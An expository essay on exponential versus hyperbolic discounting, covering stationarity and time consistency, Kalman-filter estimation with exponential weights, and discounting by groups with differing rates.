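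The usual explanation for why people break their plans is that they discount hyperbolically, meaning that their tastes stay fixed but they are more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones. Of the three properties, such people satisfy only time invariance. Twelve students in the main experiment satisfied only time invariance, but only three of them were more impatient about immediate payments.

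Some of the stationary but inconsistent students may have run short of cash. Ten of the 25 took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list. Distrust could explain the students who were consistent but not stationary. A student who doubts that the experimenter will come back wants extra money for waiting at all, but would wait a fifth week for little more once the fourth week's payment seemed safe. Halevy's *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (2015) describes an earlier experiment with $10 payments that offers a little support for this explanation. Four of the 28 students in the first wave were consistent but not stationary, and none of the 30 in the second. Halevy suspected that the first-wave students had come to trust the experimenters during the study.

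Mistakes probably explain part of the pattern too. A student whose true answer to all three questions is $104, but who makes a mistake on one list, will appear to satisfy exactly one condition. If mistakes were equally likely on every list, the three groups that satisfy one condition should be about the same size, but the stationary group is much larger than the other two. Tastes or finances may have changed over the four weeks, or students may have found it easy to repeat themselves because they gave answers A and B in one sitting.

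### Strotz's argument

Many people do not have stationary preferences, but that does not settle whether they should. The best-known argument that they should is in Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise her plan at any moment. He proved that she will always keep to her original plan only if she discounts exponentially.

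For example, suppose a saver has €110 to spend over three years and earns no interest, and her utility each year is the logarithm of what she spends that year. Her best plan is to spend in proportion to her weights. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, she plans to spend €60, €30 and €20. A year later she has €50 left, and her weights for the two remaining years are now 1 and 1/2. She therefore spends about €33 and leaves about €17, although nothing unexpected has happened. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 she would have kept to her plan, because the second year would count twice as much as the third both at the start and a year later.

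The argument depends on a form of time invariance, in which the discount depends on the distance from the present and not on the calendar date. Strotz calls this condition crucial. Suppose instead that the weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 belong to the calendar years 2027, 2028 and 2029, and do not shift as time passes. In 2028 the saver still weights 2028 and 2029 in the ratio 3 to 2, so she spends €30 and leaves €20 as planned. She never changes her plan, even though her weights are not exponential.

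In Strotz's formula, the discount depends only on the delay, but the utility of consumption may also depend on the date. His example is champagne on his birthday, 26 September. On 20 September he might prefer one bottle on the 26th to two on the 27th, but two bottles on the 28th to one on the 27th. These preferences are not stationary, because moving both options a day later reverses his choice. If he still has the same preferences on the 25th, he is consistent, and he can discount exponentially throughout. Strotz's theorem therefore supports exponential weights, but it supports stationary preferences only if utility is also the same on every date.

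Strotz found nothing "patently irrational" in the conflict with oneself that leads a person to revise her plans, provided she takes it into account. The saver could restrict her later choices, as Strotz did by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. Or she could choose the best plan among those she will actually follow.

### The threat of exploitation

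Later writers made exponential discounting a standard of rationality by arguing that others could exploit anyone who departed from it. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, illustrates this with a person who halves the value of anything a week or more away. She prefers $100 now to $110 in a week, which is worth $55 to her. But she prefers $110 in two weeks, also worth $55, to $100 in one week, which is worth $50.

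Suppose she owns a claim to $100 in one week. A dealer could charge her a small fee to exchange it for $110 in two weeks. A week later, she would pay another fee to exchange that claim for $100 immediately. She would then have the same $100 on the same date as under her original claim, less two fees.

The second exchange requires her to have the same preference between "now" and "in a week" next week as she has today. This is time invariance again, which usually goes unstated here. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, points out that nobody can exploit her if she sticks to her earlier choice, even though her preferences are not stationary.

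Stationary preferences do not protect a saver from exploitation either. On 1 March, the saver whose utility changes to the square root of the amount would pay a little to exchange €100 on 29 March for €115 on 5 April, because she would accept as little as €111.10. On 29 March she would pay a little to reverse the exchange, because she would then require €123.50 to wait. The threat of exploitation is therefore an argument for time consistency, and it supports stationarity only if time invariance is also assumed.

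### Callender's argument from neutrality

Callender therefore looks for explicit premises that would support stationarity. He starts from temporal neutrality, the view that when something happens in a life should not in itself matter to its value, and divides it into two claims. Tensed neutrality is the claim that it should not matter whether an event is past, present or future. This implies time consistency, because the passage of time changes only how far off the payments are. Tenseless neutrality is the claim that an event's calendar date should not matter, which implies time invariance. By Halevy's result, time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, and with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other conditions they imply exponential discounting.

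The derivation is valid, but Callender doubts both premises. Against time consistency, he says that he used to prefer chocolate ice cream to coffee, now does not, and sees no reason to honour the old preference. Against time invariance, he points out that people care about dates because of anniversaries, wars and financial collapses. A defender could reply that Strotz cares about his birthday, not about 26 September as such, so his preference would move if his birthday did. Callender finds it unpromising to separate pure preferences about time from impure ones in this way. He has more sympathy for the philosopher Katie Steele's proposal to put everything that depends on the calendar into the utility of the outcome and leave only distance from the present in the discount, as Strotz's formula already does.

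Neutrality is also difficult to reconcile with discounting. If neither nearness to the present nor the date matters, there seems to be little reason to care that one reward comes a week before another. Greene reports in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that defenders of neutrality take the rational discount to be zero. Zero discounting is exponential, with q = 1, so Callender's conclusion still holds, but it does not support any particular q below 1.

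### Wine every now and then

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz finds some normative appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. He imagines someone who likes to drink wine occasionally but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows she will have a glass in nine days. She prefers having wine today to not having it, but prefers not having wine in ten days to having it. Her preferences are not stationary, but she and her later self agree about what she should drink on day 10.

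Halevy's theorem implies that she must violate time invariance, and she does, because today she wants wine "today" and in ten days she will not. This is surprising, because time invariance looked like the harmless assumption that her basic tastes stay the same, and they have. Her preference changes because of what she drank the day before. Schwarz concludes that time invariance is mistaken because it ignores context, and that Halevy's framework assumes, despite a footnote to the contrary, that an outcome's value does not depend on what comes before and after it.

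The theorem still holds, since it applies to any preferences over dated outcomes, including these. Schwarz objects to reading time invariance as "her tastes do not change". He suggests comparing whole histories, including the past. If her tastes are fixed in that sense and she is consistent, she must rank two histories the same way when everything in both, including the wine she drank earlier, moves by ten days. This is much weaker than stationarity, which requires the same ranking when the glass of wine moves but the past does not.

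We can repair the champagne example in the same way, by counting birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne. But champagne that arrives a day late is not birthday champagne, so stationarity no longer applies to the choice. Building more context into outcomes makes stationarity easier to accept, but it also means that stationarity restricts fewer choices.

### When tastes change

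The saver whose utility function changed to a square root kept a discount factor of 0.9 throughout, although she was neither time consistent nor time invariant. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, a University of Manchester discussion paper, Webb (2026) asks what principle could justify keeping the same weights while tastes change. The question arises in practice in government, where ministers change but each must use the official discount rates.

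Webb compares periods instead of payments. Suppose that in 2027 a minister considers better parks from 2030 to 2035 just as good as better parks from 2035 to 2042. She therefore gives the two periods equal weight. Her successor might prefer to improve roads. Webb's main condition, time tradeoff invariance, requires that a successor in 2037 give equal weight to the periods from 2040 to 2045 and from 2045 to 2052, whichever improvement he considers. Given a few standard conditions, time tradeoff invariance holds if and only if every minister discounts by the same function of delay and applies it to his or her own current utility.

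This function can have almost any decreasing shape. To make it exponential, Webb adds time tradeoff consistency, which requires a successor in 2029 to give equal weight to the original two periods. The two ministers may undo each other's plans because one wants parks and the other roads, but they agree about how much each year counts. Exponential weights therefore require time invariance only for the weights, so tastes can change. Webb proves that full time invariance holds within this model only if utility never changes.

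Governments disagree about whether to accept the extra condition. The United States uses a constant discount rate of 2 per cent a year. The United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays from 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent after that. If each rate applies to the years in its own band, a British official today should prefer a benefit of £103.2 million in 41 years to one of £100 million in 40 years, because the extra year is discounted at only 3 per cent. Fifteen years later, when the delays are 26 and 25 years, the extra year is discounted at 3.5 per cent and the official should prefer the £100 million, even if everyone's tastes have stayed the same.

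Webb's ministers act as if their own tastes will last forever. A minister who expected her successor to dig up the parks might try to bind him, as Strotz's planner binds herself. The problem is different when members of a group disagree at the same moment, but the same distinction helps. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that a group's preferences can be time consistent without being stationary.

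### Waiting without news

In Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's model, the engineer's belief does not depend on the time of day, so time invariance is built in. Stationarity of beliefs then means that waiting without news does not change her belief. Despite its name, this condition is closer to time consistency than to stationarity of preferences, because it compares her beliefs at two different times.

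This makes it easier to defend, at least when the question is about a fixed fact. Suppose the engineer wants to know which fault stopped the machine this morning. Her hyperbolic rule raises her probability for fault 3 from 22.4 to 26.2 per cent over ten hours without news. At the start she would sell, for €22.50, a bet that pays €100 if fault 3 was responsible. Ten hours later she would buy it back for €26.10, and so lose €3.60 whatever the fault was. The dealer only needs to know her rule, which need not satisfy time invariance. But this argument alone does not require exponential weights, since the forward-measured weights of Cormode and colleagues would protect her just as well.

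But if the fact is fixed and the signals are equally good records of it, it is hard to see why their age should matter. A reading taken an hour after the breakdown is no worse as evidence about the breakdown by evening. So in the clearest case for stationarity, q should probably be 1.

Old information deserves less weight mainly when the engineer wants to know the state of something that changes. Suppose she is fairly sure that a colleague is in the office, with probabilities of 0.8 for the office, 0.1 for the workshop and 0.1 for the canteen. Over a typical day, he spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent of his time in these places. Each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that he moves on, and where he goes follows those percentages. After ten hours without news, the chance that he has not moved on is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35. Her belief should then be

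$$0.35\times(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)+0.65\times(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)\approx(0.61,\,0.23,\,0.17)$$

An observer's evidence can become less informative over time even when the chance of a change is constant, and the same is true of evidence about any quantity that tends to return to its usual level. A dealer cannot profit from her change of mind, because a bet on "He is in the office now" at nine in the morning and one at seven in the evening are bets on different claims.

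Stationarity can still be right for a best estimate of something that changes. If a machine's temperature is equally likely to drift up or down, and has no usual level, the engineer should keep the same estimate while she waits but become less sure of it.

If the operator has promised to ring if the noise returns, ten hours without a call are themselves a signal that it has not, and the engineer can change her belief without violating stationarity. An event at a known time is harder to accommodate. If a mechanic always replaces the oil filter at noon, an oil test from 11 a.m. is much less useful for judging the machine at 12.30 than at 11.30, while a test from 1 p.m. is nearly as useful after an hour and a half as after half an hour. A weight that depends only on a signal's age cannot capture this difference, whether or not it is exponential.

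## Exponential weights in recursive estimation

Many people weight old data exponentially because it needs almost no memory, without ever asking whether waiting should change a belief. A recursive method updates the last answer with each new item instead of reprocessing the old ones, and exponential weighting is probably the simplest such method for information that goes out of date.

### Two running totals

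The engineer can average her signals without storing them. She can keep one running total of the weights and another of the beliefs multiplied by their weights. Each hour she multiplies both totals by q. If a signal x has just arrived, she then adds w(x) to the first total and w(x)f(x) to the second. Her belief is the second total divided by the first. The table shows this calculation for her three signals, starting when the operator's remark arrives, with q = 0.5.

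| Hour | New signal | Total weight | Weighted total for faults 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c (weight 1) | 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| 1 | b (weight 2) | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.25, 1.65, 0.6 |
| 2 | a (weight 1) | 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 | 0.925, 0.925, 0.4 |
| 3 | none | 1.125 | 0.4625, 0.4625, 0.2 |

Dividing the last row by 1.125 gives (0.411, 0.411, 0.178), the same belief as before. In the last hour, with no new signal, both totals halve, so the belief stays the same.

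Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, use running totals like these to fit a wide range of statistical models to data that change over time. If one signal of weight 1 arrives every hour, the total weight settles at 1/(1 − q), which is 2 when q is 0.5. From then on the engineer can forget the total weight and store only her latest estimate:

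$$\text{new estimate}=q\times\text{old estimate}+(1-q)\times\text{new reading}$$

This is exponential smoothing. Forecasters often apply the formula from the first reading, so they must make up an earlier estimate to start from. *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing* (2024) writes the recursion out in full, which shows that this starting value keeps a weight of q to the power of n after n readings. With q = 0.9, the first guess still has 35 per cent of the weight after ten readings. Using two totals that start at zero avoids the problem, since they contain no first guess.

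### What a small memory can compute

The argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose the engineer may keep only one number S about past readings, must update it by the same linear rule every hour, and may not look at a clock. Then the rule is

$$S_t=aS_{t-1}+b\,y_t=b\,(y_t+a\,y_{t-1}+a^2y_{t-2}+\dots)$$

where y is the reading. A reading of age k has the weight b times a to the power of k, whatever a and b are. If every reading must have a positive weight, a must be positive, and the weights are exponential with q = a. The total weight she divides by needs the same a, because otherwise a thermometer that always showed 70 degrees would lead her to some other estimate.

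This argument for exponential weights is much shorter than Proposition 1's and needs neither richness nor stationarity. It works for a yes-or-no question or a single temperature. But its premise concerns storage rather than good reasoning. An engineer with a notebook, or with a computer that can easily hold a year of hourly readings, has no reason to accept it.

The premise must also require an update rule that is linear and does not depend on the clock. If the rule may depend on the clock, one pair of totals can also handle the forward-measured weights of Cormode and colleagues, which never change once an item has arrived. Without linearity, a single number with unlimited decimal places could hold every past reading in its digits, and the rule could extract the readings and weight them in any way.

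With several totals that feed into each other, more shapes become possible. Let z be the list of totals, H the table of numbers that says how much of each total passes into each of the others every hour, V how a new reading enters, and U how the engineer combines the totals at the end. A reading of age k then has the weight

$$U^{T}H^{k}V$$

By a standard result about powers of matrices, this weight is a sum of terms of the form λ to the power of k, each possibly multiplied by a polynomial in k. The numbers λ can be complex, in which case the weights oscillate. If a λ is zero, the engineer can freely choose the weights of the few newest ages, because a total can hold a reading for an hour and then pass it on. A window of three hourly readings, for example, needs three totals, which take as much storage as the readings themselves.

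The polynomials appear when one total is added to another. Suppose the engineer keeps a second total, halves both totals every hour, and then adds the first total's updated value to the second. The second total gives a reading of age k the weight (k + 1) × 0.5^k, which is 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.31 for the first five ages. These weights are not stationary, because two readings of ages 0 and 1 count equally, but an hour later the newer one counts for a third more than the older.

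Diekmann, Gyllenberg and Metz (2017), in *Finite Dimensional State Representation of Linear and Nonlinear Delay Systems*, prove a continuous-time counterpart for quantities that depend on their own past, such as a population's birth rate. A finite set of ordinary differential equations can replace the full history if and only if the influence of the past is a sum of exponentials, possibly multiplied by powers of the delay. Erlang had used the idea in queueing theory, where a customer passes through several stages of service, each lasting an exponentially distributed time.

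No finite number of such totals can produce the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+k), which approach zero more slowly than any decaying exponential. If every λ is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the weights the totals produce eventually fall at least as fast as some exponential. If any λ that contributes to the weights has magnitude 1 or larger, the weights do not approach zero.

### The question Muth asked

A third way to derive exponential weights is to ask when they give the most accurate forecast. In 1956 the economist Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of their past income. He justified this informally, as a plausible way to use the past. In a 1960 paper, John Muth asked how income would have to behave for this forecast to be the best one. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* reconstructs his answer with the Kalman filter, a standard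 method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

In Muth's answer, income has a lasting part and a passing part. The lasting part follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount each period with no tendency to come back. The passing part is noise that affects only one period. A machine's temperature, read every hour with an imperfect thermometer, could behave the same way.

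Take the variance of the thermometer's noise as 1, and let s be the variance of the temperature's hourly movement. Before a new reading, the engineer has an old estimate whose error has variance P. She gives the reading a share K, called the Kalman gain, and the old estimate the remaining 1 − K. The two errors are independent, so the error of the mixture has variance

$$(1-K)^2P+K^2$$

which is smallest when K = P/(P + 1). Substituting this value shows that the smallest variance is itself equal to K. In the next hour the temperature moves and adds s, so the new P is K + s. After many readings P and K stop changing. Putting P = K + s into K = P/(P + 1) gives

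$$K^2+sK-s=0$$

If s is 0.5, then K is 0.5 and P is 1. With a constant K, the engineer is doing exponential smoothing. A reading of age k has weight K(1 − K)^k, so q = 1 − K.

Accuracy therefore determines the size of the discount factor, which Proposition 1 left open. In QuantEcon's example the noise has five times the standard deviation of the movement, so s is 0.04, K is about 0.18 and q is about 0.82, which gives a half-life of three and a half readings. q is lower if the temperature moves more between readings or the thermometer is more accurate. If the temperature never moves, all readings should get equal weight and q is 1, its maximum in this model. Muth also found that the same estimate is the best forecast for every later period, since nobody can predict which way a random walk will go.

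The optimality has two qualifications. First, *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) notes that the Kalman filter is the best linear method in general but the best of all methods only when the noise is Gaussian. Second, the model is quite specific. Cipra and Hanzák (2008) point out in *Exponential Smoothing for Irregular Time Series* that if the one-step errors of exponential smoothing are uncorrelated and have constant variance, the data must follow one particular time-series model, of which Muth's random walk with noise is an instance. The engineer can therefore check her errors for correlation. If her forecasts are too low several times in a row, and then too high for several more, her estimate is probably adjusting too slowly.

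### A missed reading

Muth's result assumes a reading at every step. Suppose the engineer misses one. With s = 0.5, the variance of her error was 0.5 after her last reading, and two hours of movement raise it to 1.5, so the next reading should have a share of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Weighting by q to the power of age instead gives it a share of 1/1.5, or two thirds, because the older readings had a total weight of 2, which two hours reduce to 0.5. The difference increases with the gap.

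| Hours since the last reading | Best share for the new reading | Share when weighting by 0.5 to the power of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.846 | 0.998 |

After ten hours, the exponential rule gives the old estimate almost no weight. The best rule still gives it 15 per cent, because the variance from a random walk grows by a fixed amount each hour, not a fixed proportion.

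The missed reading also changes the relative weights of the others. When the engineer has every reading, the newest counts four times as much as the one from two hours earlier, but without the reading in between, it should count only three times as much. Under Theorem 1, two signals keep the same relative weight in every set, so the best estimate must violate strict weighted averaging.

Three readings are enough to show the violation. The engineer's thermometer showed 73 degrees two hours ago, 71 one hour ago and 70 now, and she has no other information about the temperature. Her best estimate from the oldest and newest readings is one third of 73 plus two thirds of 70, which is 71. Her best estimate from the middle reading alone is also 71, so averaging requires the estimate from all three to be 71. But the best shares for the three, from newest to oldest, are 11/21, 6/21 and 4/21, which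 give an estimate of 70.86, so averaging fails even though stationarity holds throughout.

Averaging fails here because the readings share errors. Neither of the two older readings reflects what the temperature did in the last hour, so they partly repeat each other, and the oldest deserves more weight when the middle one is missing. Fixed weights would be right if the signals' errors were independent. For example, the engineer might want to know how much metal was in the oil when the machine stopped, and have several samples that are deteriorating in separate bottles. If their errors are independent and the variance doubles every hour, the best weights are exactly exponential with q = 0.5, whichever samples she has. In cases like this, the most accurate weights also satisfy Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's conditions.

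The loss from using exponential weights with uneven gaps seems to be small in practice. Cipra and Hanzák simulated twelve series of 3,000 observations with random gaps and compared their optimal method with Wright's, which weights each observation by q to the power of its age. They tuned each method to each series. The typical forecast errors never differed by more than half a per cent, and Wright's method was occasionally slightly more accurate.

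However, Wright's method needed a different q for each pattern of gaps. Cipra and Hanzák generated some of the series with a true smoothing factor of 0.4, which corresponds to q = 0.6. When the gaps ranged from one to ten steps, the best q for Wright's method was 0.81, while their own method recovered a smoothing factor of 0.404. They find the dependence on gaps annoying, with good reason, because the discount factor should describe how quickly the data go out of date, and here it also depends on how often observations are made.

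The same thing happens with even gaps. If the engineer reads the thermometer every half hour instead of every hour, the movement between readings has a variance of 0.25, and the best q is about 0.61 per half hour. That compounds to about 0.37 over a full hour, compared with 0.5 for hourly readings, because old readings lose value faster when there are more new ones to replace them.

### Estimates that should move during a wait

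The engineer's estimate stays still while she waits because a random walk has no trend, but many quantities do have one. *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation* (2026) tracks the prevalence of an infectious disease with a filter that estimates both a level and a slope. On a day without usable data, the filter makes no correction, but the level keeps moving along the slope. This violates stationarity, but in the middle of an outbreak it is surely right. The filter can also violate averaging, because readings of 2 per cent yesterday and 3 per cent today may together lead to a forecast of 4 per cent tomorrow, although neither reading would alone.

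Such a filter also keeps several totals. Each estimate is a fixed matrix times the last estimate plus a fixed vector times the new reading, so the weights on past readings are again sums of exponentials, each possibly multiplied by a polynomial.

Other quantities return to a known mean. Suppose the machine's usual temperature is 60 degrees, and each hour the temperature moves a fifth of the way back to it, apart from random movements with a variance of 0.68. The variance of the engineer's error before a reading is then

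$$P=0.8^2K+0.68$$

and the steady gain is again 0.5. But before each new reading she must move her old estimate a fifth of the way to 60. A reading therefore keeps only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its share each hour. The readings have shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.08 and so on, which add up to five sixths. The remaining sixth belongs to the mean.

The readings still have exponential weights relative to each other, but stationarity fails, as it did when the engineer had a fixed prior. If her estimate is 70 degrees and she hears nothing for ten hours, it should fall to about 61, because the readings' combined share of the weight falls from 83 to 9 per cent. If she kept the estimate at 70, as Proposition 1 requires, she would be ignoring something she knows about the machine.

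Donker van Heel and Shephard obtain a similar fading from an exponentially weighted average. In their method, each period contributes a real observation and an expected one based on the long-run mean, and a setting between 0 and 1 divides the weight between them. When real observations stop, the expected ones continue. In one of their simulations, q is 0.93 and real observations have 95 per cent of each period's weight. With these settings, their formula reduces the real observations' share to 90 per cent after ten periods without a new one and to 34 per cent after fifty.

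In effect, the engineer would write down an imaginary reading of 60 degrees every hour. This formally reconciles the fading with Proposition 1, because an hour with an imaginary reading counts as an hour with a signal. But the rate of fading may not be the best one. For the machine above, the distance from the mean should shrink by a fifth every hour from the start, whereas imaginary readings with little weight have little effect at first.

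### Start-up, sudden changes and long memory

Even for a random walk with hourly readings, exponential weights are best only after the gain has settled. With s = 0.5 and no prior information, the newest reading's share should be 1, then 0.6, 0.524 and 0.506. The two running totals give it 1, 0.667, 0.571 and 0.533, which is slightly too much after the first reading. The difference soon disappears here, but Donker van Heel and Shephard find that it is largest and lasts longest when the quantity hardly moves compared with the noise, because an early reading then stays useful for a long time.

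The gain also changes if the noise or the movement does. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) uses a Kalman filter to estimate how frequently events occur. With constant variances, the filter is equivalent to exponential weighting with a time constant of

$$-\Delta t/\ln(1-K)$$

where Δt is the time between readings. The time constant is the age at which a weight has fallen to about 37 per cent, or 1.44 hours for the engineer's hourly readings with K = 0.5. But the noise in a count of events depends on the rate of events itself. Allowing for this leads to Abramson's square-root law, under which the span of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate. Four times as many events would halve it, so no single q is right throughout.

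Sudden changes cause more trouble. Suppose the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and after a long series of readings near 70 the engineer gets two readings of 90. With a gain of 0.5, her estimate goes to 80 and then 85. If she knows that the temperature is usually steady but jumps when a part breaks, she should conclude that it has jumped and put her estimate close to 90. If the last two readings had been 71, the older ones would still have been useful. The right weight for an old reading therefore depends on the values of the new ones, so it can't be set by age alone.

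Some quantities have long memory, so the influence of the past falls off like a power of the delay. The best weights then fall off too slowly for any fixed set of running totals to reproduce exactly at all ages, but they can be approximated. *On Erlang ODE approximations of differential equations with distributed time delays* (2025) replaces a general pattern of delayed influence with a mixture of the chained exponentials that Erlang used, which turns the problem into ordinary differential equations. With enough terms, such a mixture can match a smooth curve as closely as desired over any limited range of ages, though each extra stage requires one more running total.

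## Mixing several decay rates

Information often goes out of date at several speeds, and a single discount factor can match only one of them. One remedy is to average several exponential curves, but the average is not itself exponential. The table shows the engineer's equal average of two curves, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per hour.

| Age in hours | 0.9 to the power of age | 0.5 to the power of age | Average | Factor over the next hour |
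|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 0.311 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.899 |

The average loses 30 per cent in its first hour but only about 10 per cent in its eleventh, whereas an exponential curve would have the same number in every row of the last column. A single discount factor of about 0.84 would also reach 0.175 at ten hours, but it would give a weight of 0.84 instead of 0.70 at one hour.

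The factor over the next hour is an average of 0.9 and 0.5, weighted by how much of each curve is left. After one hour the slow curve supplies 0.9 of a total of 1.4, or 64 per cent, so the factor is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.757. After ten hours the slow curve supplies 99.7 per cent, because the fast curve has almost vanished. With any number of curves, the factor keeps rising towards the largest discount factor in the mixture, unless all the discount factors are equal, in which case it stays constant.

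### How a mixture becomes hyperbolic

Hyperbolic weights need infinitely many curves, with some decay rates as close to zero as you like. Let λ be a decay rate, so that the weight at age t is e to the power of −λt. Suppose the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small rates are more common than large ones. The average weight at age t is then

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1/k}{t+1/k}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

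Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, derive the case k = 1 differently. They imagine a society whose members' discount factors q are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Averaging q^t over the members gives 1/(1+t). The two mixtures are the same because −ln q is exponentially distributed with mean 1 when q is uniform.

Some curves that flatten with delay are not mixtures of this kind. Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic weights, which are 1 for the present and βqᵗ for each later period t, with β below 1. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, point out that no average of exponentials produces these weights. After the first period, the discount factor between successive periods is constant, so every exponential in the average would need the same q, and the average would then have no extra drop at the start. The exception is a mixture that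 includes a discount factor of 0, which represents someone who cares only about the present.

### Not knowing the rate

Such a mixture can represent an agent's uncertainty about a single rate. In 1998 Sozou used this idea to explain hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone is waiting for a reward that could disappear at any moment, with a constant hazard rate that she does not know. If she weights the reward by the probability that it will still be there, she has to average that probability over the possible hazard rates. An exponential distribution of hazard rates gives hyperbolic weights.

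This person has no reason to break her plans, even though her weights are hyperbolic. Suppose she thinks the reward is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of surviving each week. If it is still there after ten weeks, she should be 99.7 per cent sure that the chance is 0.9. She now gives it a 0.899 chance of surviving the eleventh week, which is the chance she would have given at the start if told that it would survive the first ten. In the hyperbolic case, her k falls to k/(1+kc) after a wait of c. Her preferences are therefore time consistent, and they violate time invariance because she has learned from the reward's survival. She would go back on her plans only if she ignored this evidence.

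A mixture may also explain why the hazard fell with age in most of Karhade's records of facts. If some facts are volatile and others stable, the volatile ones drop out first, so the average hazard of the remaining facts falls even though each fact's own hazard is constant. Exponential weights could then be wrong for the collection even if they are right for each fact.

### Disagreeing about the rate

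The other reading is that several people have different rates. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, treated disagreement as if it were uncertainty. He collected opinions from 2,160 economists about the interest rate to use for projects against climate change. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, give the average answer as 3.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.94. A gamma distribution generalises the exponential distribution by letting the standard deviation σ differ from the mean μ. Averaging over it gives a weight of

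$$\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2 t}{\mu}\right)^{-\mu^2/\sigma^2}$$

which is the hyperbolic formula when σ equals μ. With the economists' answers, the effective rate falls from 3.96 per cent now to 1.9 per cent after 50 years and 1.2 per cent after 100. A benefit of €1 million in 100 years is worth about €122,000 today. At a constant 3.96 per cent it would be worth about €19,000.

Everyone's opinion counts equally in the short run, but people with high rates put almost no weight on the distant future, so they have little influence on how the average treats it. In the very long run, according to *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025), "a dictatorship of the patient takes hold". The more the rates vary, the faster this happens. At the start, the effective rate falls each year by the variance of the rates, here about 0.09 percentage points. *Heterogeneous Impatience and Dynamic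 Inconsistency* proves a more general link between the spread of individual rates and the inconsistency of a consumer who represents the whole population.

If the economists were predicting future interest rates, later governments will be able to see who was right and revise the rate. But no evidence will settle a disagreement about values, and the average is then a compromise. Gollier (2014) objects in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no social preference supports the rule in general within the standard framework of discounted expected utility. The United Kingdom, France and Norway nevertheless use it for long-term policy.

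### A couple with two discount factors

Jackson and Yariv consider a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Each discounts exponentially, Constantine with a factor of 0.5 per day and Patience with 0.8, and they choose the option with the larger sum of discounted utilities. Ten units of utility today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple and 15 units tomorrow are worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the 10 units are worth 13 and the 15 units are worth 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But if they recalculate tomorrow, they will take the 10 instead. Either of them, choosing alone, would have kept to their own plan.

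Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens with any weighted sum of utilities if the members share a utility function and at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors. An artificial agent that adds up objectives with different discount factors has the same problem.

The couple could try discounting exponentially with a compromise factor, such as 0.65. But suppose a plan would add 33 units of utility today and 80 the day after tomorrow, at a cost of 104 tomorrow. To someone with discount factor q, it is worth

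$$33-104q+80q^2$$

This is +1 for both Constantine and Patience but −0.8 at the compromise factor of 0.65, so the couple would reject a plan that both of them want. A similar plan exists for every factor between 0.5 and 0.8, because a quadratic can be positive at two points and negative at any point between them. If the couple's factor is outside that range, a trade between two days is enough to create the same conflict.

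A group that discounts exponentially and never overrules its members' unanimous preferences must use one member's discount factor. Jackson and Yariv prove that, if no two members have the same factor, the group must also use that member's utility function, which makes the member a dictator. If everyone has the same discount factor, the group can average members' different utility functions and still meet both conditions.

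Majority voting does not solve the problem. If no majority shares the same discount factor, there can be three plans where one majority prefers the second to the first, another prefers the third to the second, and yet another prefers the first to the third.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to act as planners, choosing on behalf of others with different discount factors. According to the earlier working paper, blue, red and grey tokens stood for payments at three dates, and a recipient with discount factor q got 1 cent for a blue token, q cents for a red one and q² cents for a grey one. Three quarters of the planners were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the researchers' definition. Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only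 once, so the experiment tested only stationarity.

### Letting influence shift over time

Millner and Heal make the same objection to the theorem. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes stationarity, and the theorem leads to broken plans only if the group's preferences are also time invariant. Without time invariance, a group can keep to its plans by changing its members' weights over time. Each member's weight after τ days must be proportional to their initial weight times their own discount factor to the power τ.

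For the couple, Constantine's weight falls from 50 per cent today to 38 per cent tomorrow. Tomorrow they will value 15 units a day later at 10.27, more than the 10 they could have immediately, so they will wait as planned. After ten days Constantine's weight is below 1 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for the person who learned about an unknown hazard, but the couple have not learned that Patience was right.

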